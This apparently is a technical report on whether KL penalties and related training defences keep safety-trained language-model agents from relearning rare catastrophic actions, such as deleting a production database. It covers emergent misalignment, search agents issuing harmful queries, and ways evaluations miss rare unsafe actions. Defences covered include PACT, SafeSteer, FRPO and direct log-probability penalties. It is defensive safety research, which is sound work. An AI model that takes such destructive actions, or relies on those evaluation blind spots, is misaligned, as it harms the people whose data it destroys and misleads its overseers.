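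In the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced general misalignment on the legal data to 0.79% and beat the KL term on all four datasets. The model also learned the swapped operators, and it learned the material in the legal data almost as thoroughly as it did without any defence. But 15.02% of its answers to general questions were incoherent after the legal training, compared with 2.25% under the KL term. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the KL term did better on three of the four datasets, unless the researchers added more safe examples.

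For reinforcement learning, they alternated GRPO batches with supervised batches of randomly chosen safe examples. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 91.3% with 5% safe data and 93.7% with 20%, so the safe data did not interfere with learning the task. Whether it would have preserved safety in reinforcement learning remains unknown. A defence that works in supervised fine-tuning may not work in GRPO. For example, adding an "evil" direction to the model's activations during supervised fine-tuning cut emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average, because it reduced the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction. In GRPO, the same technique left accuracy at 66% in its mildest form and 38% in a stronger one.

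A KL term may also protect a model only while the term is applied. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a KL term suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment spreads after very little further training without the term. Soligo and colleagues explain that general misalignment is more stable than narrow misalignment and requires a smaller change in the weights. If the same is true of suppressed actions, a developer who uses a strong penalty in one training stage and drops it in the next could quickly lose the protection.

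### Safety gains that mostly persisted

In Plaut's ToolEmu experiments, helpfulness training largely did not undo safety training, although he had expected it to. After the safety training, he trained the same four models again on pairs of trajectories with different helpfulness scores. He used DPO in both stages, with the safety-trained model as the reference model for the second. Each run used 72 of the 144 tasks for training and the other 72 for testing, with three random splits.

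Plaut measured persistence against a model trained only for helpfulness. A value of 1 means the second stage removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means it removed all of it. Persistence averaged 0.84 at both β_DPO = 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.90) and β_DPO = 0.1 (0.76 to 0.94). Individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all of the earlier gains in helpfulness.

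A safety-trained reference is what the case for KL penalties calls for, but Plaut does not attribute the result to it, because the first stage had the same kind of regularisation towards its own starting model and still changed behaviour much more. This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, since the same β can restrain training on one dataset more than on another. The equal averages at the two values of β also suggest that regularisation mattered little, although the values differ only by a factor of two.

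Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training had little effect of any kind. Another explanation, suggested by the data, is that the helpfulness pairs did little to train the models toward unsafe behaviour, because helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated across the training trajectories (R² = 0.01). The result might have been different if the most helpful trajectories had usually been reckless.

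Even 84% persistence is compatible with many serious failures. Suppose safety training had raised the average score by one point on the scale from 0 to 3. Losing 16% of that gain would lower the average by 0.16 points. That could happen if one trajectory in 19 dropped from a perfect score to the worst, or if scores declined slightly on all the tasks. DPO on fixed trajectories also doesn't test how a policy behaves when it learns from its own attempts.

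### A reassuring average with exceptions

Cho and colleagues' theorem predicts that safety will not change if safety and success are independent. They tested this on six models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. They trained three of these themselves, apparently with β = 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter size and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter size, and the other three were public releases. They gave 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections to each model and to the version from before this training. One classifier flagged harmful answers, and another scored harmfulness from 0 to 4.

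On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points and the harmfulness score by 0.019. By contrast, two models that other groups had trained with supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning gave harmful answers 24.75 percentage points more often than their starting model, and their harmfulness scores were 0.828 higher.

However, the average for reinforcement learning obscures increases in four of the six models. On BeaverTails, the largest collection with 1,000 prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose by between 0.6 and 5.8 percentage points in these four. The other two models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that had not gone through instruction tuning, and the rate fell from 62.6% to 52.6% in one and 38.0% in the other.

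The largest rise was in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had been the safest model before training. Its rate of harmful answers to the BeaverTails prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the difference is almost four standard errors. On the four smaller collections, its rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. The pooled result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning preserves safety in models that are already safe.

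The penalty can't explain much of the advantage over supervised fine-tuning either. At these values of β, it barely restrains training on a pass-or-fail reward, and the paper includes no runs that vary β alone. On-policy training is a likelier explanation, since it preserved earlier abilities in the forgetting experiments even without a penalty.

### Why the results differ

The table summarises the four studies.

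| Study | Later training | Reference and KL strength | Effect on safety | KL strength varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GRPO or PPO for search | Presumably the starting model; β = 0.001 | About 10 points lower out of 100 when a search comes first | No |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Supervised, on harmful data | Starting model; λ from 0.01 to 1 | At λ = 0.1, over 90% less general misalignment than without the KL term | Yes |
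| Plaut | DPO for helpfulness | Safety-trained model; β_DPO = 0.05 or 0.1 | 84% of the gains persist | By a factor of two |
| Cho and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code | Presumably the starting model; apparently 0.0001 or 0.001 in their own runs | 3.2 points fewer harmful answers on average, with some increases | No |

The search agents and the mathematics and code models were all trained with very weak penalties or, for the public releases, unknown ones, so penalty strength does not explain why the search agents did worse.

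The relation between the reward and unsafe behaviour explains more. A search agent is rewarded for turning a question faithfully into a query, so a harmful question leads to a harmful query. To stay safe, the agent would have to search for something else, such as the legal consequences of money laundering, and training on trivia discourages that habit. Solving equations has no such connection with answering harmful requests, and Plaut's helpfulness pairs had almost none with safety. For the database agent, the connection would probably depend on the task. Training it to write efficient queries might not affect deletion, while training it to finish migrations without stopping to ask could weaken the habit that kept deletion rare.

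This problem also occurs with skills other than search. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning aligned models on agent tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. They tested web navigation and code generation. Their remedy leaves the training unchanged and adds automatically chosen text to the start of the agent's responses to steer it towards refusing harmful requests.

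The studies also differ in how thoroughly they tested for lost safety. Yang and colleagues found most of the damage only after forcing an early search. Neither Plaut nor Cho and colleagues used a comparable trigger, so they could have missed a similar weakness. The models also differed in how safe they were before further training. As released by their developers, all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tried scored poorly for safety on ToolEmu, and the mathematics model in the study by Cho and colleagues answered most harmful prompts from the start.

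### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose that an agent had passed every test in one of these studies without a single catastrophic action. If the true rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean result fails to exclude at the usual 95% level:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, Plaut's 72 test tasks were too few to rule out a 4% failure rate, since an agent that fails 4% of tasks still has a 5.3% chance of passing all 72.

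| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 871 | 0.34% |
| 1,418 | 0.21% |
| 300,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

At update 921 of the running example, π(c) is 10⁻⁵, so an evaluation with 72 visits to the hazardous context would miss the relapse 99.93% of the time.

Only trials that give the agent an opportunity to take the catastrophic action count towards n. If five of the 72 tasks involved data that the agent could delete, five trials without a deletion would still be consistent with a deletion rate of up to 45%. Repeating those five tasks with new seeds would give a better estimate for them but provide little evidence about other databases.

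The way an evaluation selects tokens can hide a rare action even more thoroughly. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so an action with probability 10⁻⁵ would never appear, however many times they repeated the test. Cho and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones rarer. If one token has nearly all the probability, this reduces another token's probability from 10⁻⁵ to about 5 × 10⁻⁹. They also sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens, which may exclude the dangerous one. These choices are reasonable for measuring typical behaviour, but a deployed agent with other settings could take actions that the evaluation could not have shown.

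### The missing experiment

None of the four studies varies β in reinforcement learning for agents while measuring safety, and none tracks the log-probability of a suppressed action. Tracking it would be easy. A researcher can append the deletion command to a fixed hazardous context, run the model once and add up the log-probabilities of the command's tokens. This works as well for a probability of 10⁻⁹ as for one of 10⁻², and the agent never has to delete anything. Ren and Sutherland made similar measurements during supervised fine-tuning.

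A direct test would start from one safety-trained agent and repeat the same reinforcement learning with β at, say, 0, 0.001, 0.05 and 0.3, using several seeds for each. At every checkpoint, the researchers would record ln π(c) in a fixed set of hazardous contexts and the number of deletions sampled so far. If, before any rollout contained a deletion, ln π(c) rose at β = 0 but stayed level at β = 0.05, that would be evidence of indirect protection. If it rose equally at both values, the penalty would have had no effect on ln π(c) in that period. Comparing performance on the training task would show whether a strong penalty had merely prevented the agent from learning.

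The contexts should include some that resemble the training tasks and some that do not, because the penalty measures departures from the reference model only in contexts that the training rollouts reach. Researchers would also need to track more than one command. An agent can destroy a database by dropping its tables, deleting the storage volume or restoring an empty backup over it, and one of these can become more likely while the others do not. The decisive step may also be a sentence in the agent's plan, which a fixed list of commands would miss.

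## Penalties that do not wait for the policy to sample the action

Developers can use the log-probability of a deletion command in a fixed context, ln π(c), as a training penalty as well as a measurement. If they choose the contexts and actions themselves, the penalty no longer depends on what the policy samples. But most formulas still multiply the pull on an action by its probability, which makes the pull weak for rare actions, so choosing the contexts is not enough by itself.

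### A direct penalty on listed actions

The developer writes a list of hazardous contexts s, each paired with a catastrophic action c. The safety-trained model scores every pair once, before reinforcement learning starts, and the program stores the values of ln q(c|s). During training, each pair adds a penalty of

$$\mu\,\max\big(0,\;\ln\pi(c|s)-\ln q(c|s)-m\big)$$

where μ is the strength and m is a margin. With m = ln 10, the penalty is zero until the action is ten times as likely as under the reference model. It therefore works like a tenfold ratio cap, but only for the listed pairs.

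Above the margin, the derivative with respect to c's logit is μ(1 − π(c)), which is nearly μ for a rare action. When π(c) is 10⁻⁸, the derivative of the exact reverse KL is only 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times β. Unlike the KL penalty's gradient, the direct penalty's gradient is largest when the action is rare, and it shrinks as π(c) approaches one.

In the running example, π(c) reaches 10⁻⁸ after about 230 updates. By then, the expected number of sampled deletions is about 0.001. With a step size of one and μ = 0.02, the penalty lowers ln π(c) by 0.02 per update while the drift adds 0.01, so π(c) hovers around 10⁻⁸. At that level, 1,000 visits per update produce one deletion in 100,000 updates. A penalty with μ = 0.001, the value of β in the example, would be too weak to stop the rise. It would only slow the drift from 0.01 to 0.009 per update, and π(c) would reach 10⁻⁵ at update 998 instead of 921.

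With shared weights, a step on the direct penalty changes ln π(c), to first order, by −ημ times the squared length of the gradient of ln π(c). To this order, the step never raises ln π(c), but corrections on common actions might.

A faulty test that rewards deletion is harder to counter. Suppose deletion earns 1 more than everything else and μ is 0.02. The penalty for always deleting is 0.02 × ln 10⁸, or 0.37, so always deleting still gives the higher objective. But while π(c) is below 2%, every increase adds more penalty than reward, so a policy that starts with π(c) near 10⁻⁸ would tend to stay there. μ must be at least 0.054 to remove that higher optimum.

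The program needs only the stored values of ln q(c|s), not the reference model, so developers can use it even if they lack the memory for a second model. Resetting the reference for an ordinary KL penalty would not change these values.

Researchers already score chosen text in this way to measure safety. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which proposes a defence for code-writing models, adds up the probabilities of 22 refusal openings for each request. In five models, harmful fine-tuning reduced this total from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With the defence, it was 0.34–0.77.

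In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) trained models with limits on the log-probabilities of listed behaviours. For each query, a model could answer directly, ask a follow-up question, report that the necessary tool was missing or call a tool. Training minimised the KL to a reference model that had already learned to call tools. The log-probability per token also had to stay above a floor for the correct behaviour and below a ceiling for each of the three wrong ones.

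Each training example had its own multiplier, which rose as long as the example violated its limit. In the running example, such a multiplier would rise until its pull matched the drift, so the developer would not need to know the drift in advance. Hounie and colleagues compared this with one fixed penalty for all examples and with a limit on the average violation. The violation measure, averaged over the worst 5% of test cases, was 9.4 with individual multipliers, 16 with the fixed penalty and 18 with the limit on the average. In a separate search-ranking task, a larger fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but left the largest almost unchanged.

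The same problem would arise if the code averaged the penalties over a list of 1,000 hazardous pairs. A single pair that had crossed its margin would get a thousandth of the intended penalty.

The tool-calling models had one or two billion parameters and learned from about 10,000 fixed examples. The researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions rather than letting them act, so the result is not evidence about agents in reinforcement learning. The per-token limits would also work poorly for deletion commands. A log-probability ceiling of −5 per token lets a three-token command have a probability as high as 3 × 10⁻⁷, but keeps a 20-token command below 10⁻⁴³. Limiting the command's total log-probability is safer for short destructive commands.

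### What a list misses and what it hits by mistake

An agent can destroy a database with a command that is not on the list. The penalty restrains such a command only to the extent that corrections to listed commands carry over to it through the shared weights. Suppose an unlisted command starts with probability 10⁻⁹ and drifts like the listed one, and 80% of each correction carries over to it. After update 230, its log-probability rises by 0.002 per update instead of 0.01, and we expect it to first appear in a rollout around update 2,900. If nothing carries over, we expect it around update 921, the same as with no penalty.

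Scoring the bare command also misses deletions that begin with a plan. In the earlier example, the agent writes "reset" in its plan 1% of the time and then deletes with probability 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the reference model. The agent's overall probability of deletion is 10⁻⁵, even if the command is no more likely than before without a plan.

To catch this, the developer can use contexts from the current rollouts. Whenever the agent holds production credentials, the program appends the deletion command to what the agent has written so far and scores the command without executing it. With 1,000 visits per update, about ten would include the word "reset". The reference model must then score the new contexts too, which loses the memory saving. This method also misses hazardous situations that never occur in training.

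The penalty may also suppress legitimate uses of the command. If half of each correction carries over to the same command in a test database, offsetting the drift for 700 updates lowers the command's logit there by 3.5, which cuts its odds by a factor of 33 unless the task reward counteracts the drop. The developer can counter this by setting a minimum probability for the command in contexts where it is the right choice.

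In a further experiment, Hounie and colleagues set a lower limit on the probability of refusing unsafe prompts and an upper limit on the probability of refusing safe ones. Their 7-billion-parameter model refused every unsafe test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%, compared with 9% for the other methods at the same refusal rate.

A classifier could recognise dangerous commands in any wording, but if it scores only the policy's own outputs, it cannot penalise a command until the policy samples it. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train a model to give each chat response a harm score between 0 and 1, and penalise the policy only when the average score of its responses exceeds a threshold. When π(c) is 10⁻⁵, 99% of batches contain no deletion to score, so the penalty would usually be inactive.

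Their theorem guarantees that the optimum exceeds the threshold by at most ε if the penalty strength is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. With a pass-or-fail reward, to limit the excess to one deletion in a million visits, the theorem requires a strength of at least one million. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed value. Human evaluators preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, but the work concerns chat models, not agents.

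### KL on added safety prompts

A developer can instead add hazardous contexts to the training batches and compute the full-vocabulary KL on them, without naming any forbidden action. The penalty then covers situations that the task's own rollouts never reach. If training on harmless migrations has also made the agent less likely to ask before touching production data, a KL term on production contexts directly measures and penalizes that change.

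The pull on deletion is still multiplied by π(c). If π(c) rises while the common actions keep their probabilities, adding more prompts has little effect. The method mainly preserves what the reference model usually does in dangerous situations, and deletion becomes rarer only if the shared weights link it to that behaviour.

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) trains a model on a new task while also training it to match a safety-aligned teacher's "soft" refusal labels on harmful prompts. These labels give a probability for every possible next token instead of one fixed answer. The teacher also filters harmful prompts out of the task data by comparing each prompt's internal representation with a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests.

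*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) takes its safety targets from refusals that the original aligned model generated before fine-tuning. Both papers cover defenses for ordinary fine-tuning, not for agents that learn from their own attempts. Interleaving safe examples, as Kaczér and colleagues did, is simpler, but it teaches only one recorded answer per prompt, without probabilities for the alternatives.

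### Forward KL as a deliberate choice

When the added data consist of the reference model's own answers, forward KL is the natural measure. The reference model can generate the answers once, and training on them needs no samples from the policy. Only the second part of

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi)=\sum_b q(b)\ln q(b)-\sum_b q(b)\ln\pi(b)$$

depends on the policy. A small rise in c's logit changes ln π(b) at the rate **1**[b=c] − π(c), so

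$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi)}{\partial z_c}=-\sum_b q(b)\,(\mathbf{1}[b=c]-\pi(c))=\pi(c)-q(c)$$

As before, this gradient is tiny for a rare deletion but large for a safe action that the policy has started to take less often. The next table compares the gradients at a coefficient of one. In the middle column, π(c) is 10⁻⁵ and q(c) is 10⁻⁹. In the last column, the reference model asks first 99.9% of the time and the policy does so 0.1% of the time.

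| Penalty | Push down on deletion | Push up on asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.014 |
| Forward KL | 10⁻⁵ | 0.998 |
| Direct penalty, above its margin | 1 | 0.001 |

A developer could therefore combine forward KL, to keep the agent asking, with a direct penalty on deletion.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains models to refuse harmful political requests, using supervised loss on refusals for harmful prompts and forward KL to a frozen reference for harmless ones. This split makes sense because the reference model's behaviour is worth keeping only on the harmless prompts. The evaluation includes 1,539 held-out prompts on each side of the boundary between harmful and harmless political requests to test whether the trained model refuses too much.

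Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, restrict forward KL to a small set of tokens. They have an aligned model answer harmful questions, then compare the probability it gives each token with the probability the same model gave before alignment. The tokens whose probability rises most after alignment include "I", "cannot" and "provide".

To test whether these tokens matter, they changed the logits of the top 50 tokens in the unaligned Qwen2.5-7B. Adding 5 to each logit cut the rate of successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had almost no effect.

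During later fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, holds the model's probabilities for such tokens near those of the aligned model and leaves the others mostly free. They had found that an ordinary KL penalty either failed to preserve safety or kept the model from learning the task. They tested PACT on four models and three tasks, with up to 10% harmful examples in the training data. Attack success was between 5.75% and 9.27% on one benchmark and between 13.5% and 29.5% on another, while task accuracy was about the same as with normal fine-tuning.

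These were all supervised tasks, such as school mathematics and news classification. For a database agent, the tokens would need to come from its refusals or requests for permission. The procedure would never select a deletion command, because it selects tokens that alignment makes more likely.

### Reverse KL on selected tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) applies the same restriction to reverse KL and trains on the policy's own answers. It makes a teacher from the original model by adding a "refusal direction" to the model's internal state, so that the teacher refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It then compares the teacher's token probabilities with the original model's in the first few words of these refusals. At each position, the 200 tokens whose log-probability increases most get one vote each, and the 50 tokens with the most votes form the set 𝒮.

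The student then answers 100 harmful prompts, eight times each. At every position, the loss is

$$\sum_{v\in\mathcal{S}}\pi(v)\ln\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}$$

with the steered teacher as q. The table gives the average attack success rate on seven safety benchmarks and the average score on five general ones.

| Model | Attacks before | Attacks after | General score before | General score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
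| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.64 | 63.18 |

The gains are large for the Qwen models and small for the Llama models. Restricting the tokens helped preserve other abilities. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average score on mathematics and coding was 44.92 with the restricted reverse KL, 41.05 with the whole vocabulary and 41.25 with forward KL.

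The method can fail badly if the wrong tokens are chosen. When Li and colleagues chose tokens using text generated by the original Llama-3-8B instead of the steered teacher, most of the tokens were formatting characters. The trained model inserted blank lines instead of refusing, and attack success on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

Replacing the words of refusal and explanation in SafeSteer's token set with a dangerous token would barely help while that token is rare. If deletion is the only token in the set, the derivative of the penalty with respect to its logit is π(c)(1 − π(c))(L(c) + 1). At π(c) = 10⁻⁵ and q(c) = 10⁻⁹, this is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the full reverse KL.

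The restricted sum is also no longer a true divergence, because each term is lowest when the student's probability is 1/e, or 37%, of the teacher's. For a dangerous token, this bias toward lower probabilities is in the safer direction. Rescaling the probabilities within the set to sum to one would remove the bias, but the loss would ignore the set's total probability. When Li and colleagues tried this rescaling, attacks became rarer in three of the four models, but the general score of Llama-3.2-3B fell by a further 4.76 points.

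The experiments add safety training to chat models of up to 8 billion parameters that could already refuse harmful requests. None of the models used tools, and the experiments do not show whether the refusals survive later training.

### Safety training that anticipates later changes

All the methods so far require the cooperation of whoever runs the later training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change the safety training instead. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy π whose reward stays high even if later training moves it to the worst nearby policy Q:

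$$\max_\pi\;\min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The limit ρ applies to the KL averaged over prompts, and π_ref is the model before safety training. The paper calls KL(Q‖π) the forward KL, but this report calls it the reverse KL because the later policy Q departs from π.

The worst Q multiplies each output's probability by e^{−r/λ} and normalises, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the KL limit. Substituting it leaves a reward term of

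$$-\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

A small λ gives more weight to the worst outputs, and as λ grows, the term approaches the ordinary average reward. In practice, Sabbaghi and colleagues treat λ as a hyperparameter. They modified GRPO to use this objective, which adds almost no computation.

Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B models were trained with either FRPO or GRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned on general instructions or school mathematics without any safety measures. After fine-tuning, the models trained with FRPO at λ = 0.2 refused more harmful requests than those trained with GRPO. Mistral solved 56.2% of the problems with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO after the mathematics fine-tuning, so the benefit did not come from learning less.

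FRPO also helped in a test without safety data. One model trained with GRPO and another trained with FRPO at λ = 2 both scored 73.0% on a mathematics benchmark. After supervised training on code, the GRPO model's mathematics score fell to 42.3% and the FRPO model's to 64.5%, while their coding scores were nearly equal.

When the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, safety declined in every model. A smaller λ preserved more safety, with some loss of helpfulness. This test is the closest of theirs to the database agent, but the models answered chat prompts and took no actions.

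In the safety training, a smaller β gave models whose safety held up better later, provided that the weaker penalty did not damage helpfulness or variety. This fits the reference model's role at that stage. It predates safety training, so a strong penalty towards it leaves less room to find a robust policy.

FRPO's reward term is less useful for an action that is already suppressed. Suppose the safety reward is 0 for deletion and 1 for everything else. With λ = 0.2, the term becomes 1 − 0.2 ln(1 + 147π(c)), which pushes against deletion about 29 times as strongly as an ordinary reward. But when π(c) is 10⁻⁹, that push is only about 29 × 10⁻⁹, which is far too small to matter, and training can't apply it until the policy samples a deletion.

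Even a perfect solution would leave the later policy free to move within the KL limit. Most of the fine-tuning runs in the paper ended with a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 per token, which is 2 to 30 nats for an answer of 100 tokens. A limit of 10 nats lets an action with probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference model occur in about half of all episodes.

### Oversampling deletions in simulation

With a simulated database, training can include deletions without doing any damage. On 1% of simulated visits, the program makes the agent delete, whatever the policy would have chosen. An importance weight of about π(c)/0.01 then corrects for deletions happening more often than they would under the policy.

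With 1,000 visits per update, ten contain a deletion. At π(c) = 10⁻⁹, each of the ten has a weight of 10⁻⁷. If deletion earns a reward of −1, the ten together lower c's logit by 10⁻⁹ at a step size of one. Ordinary sampling produces the same decrease on average, because the weights restore the factor π(c), so oversampling makes the decrease steady but not larger.

Because oversampling applies the penalty steadily, the developer can use a much larger negative reward. With a reward of −10 million, the ten weighted deletions lower the logit by 0.01 per update, enough from the start to offset the drift. Without oversampling, the same reward would have no effect until the policy first sampled a deletion, probably when π(c) was already near 10⁻⁵. That one sample would then change the logit by 10,000 if clipping did not cut the change to a small fraction of that.

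Another option is to leave out the weights. Ten deletions with a reward of −1 then lower the logit by 0.01 per update, whatever the value of π(c). Training no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward, and the method is essentially the direct penalty with μ = 0.01, applied in simulated contexts.

A developer can also let the model from before safety training choose the action at the dangerous step. If that model deletes data with probability 10⁻³, then 1,000 visits to the step per update yield about one deletion. The model may delete with commands nobody thought to list, but the simulator can recognise these by their effect on the data. Using this model for only one step keeps the importance weights manageable.

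The weighted version does not work with GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A single deletion in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about −3.9 whether its reward is −1 or −10 million, and the importance weight of 10⁻⁷ then reduces the correction to almost nothing.
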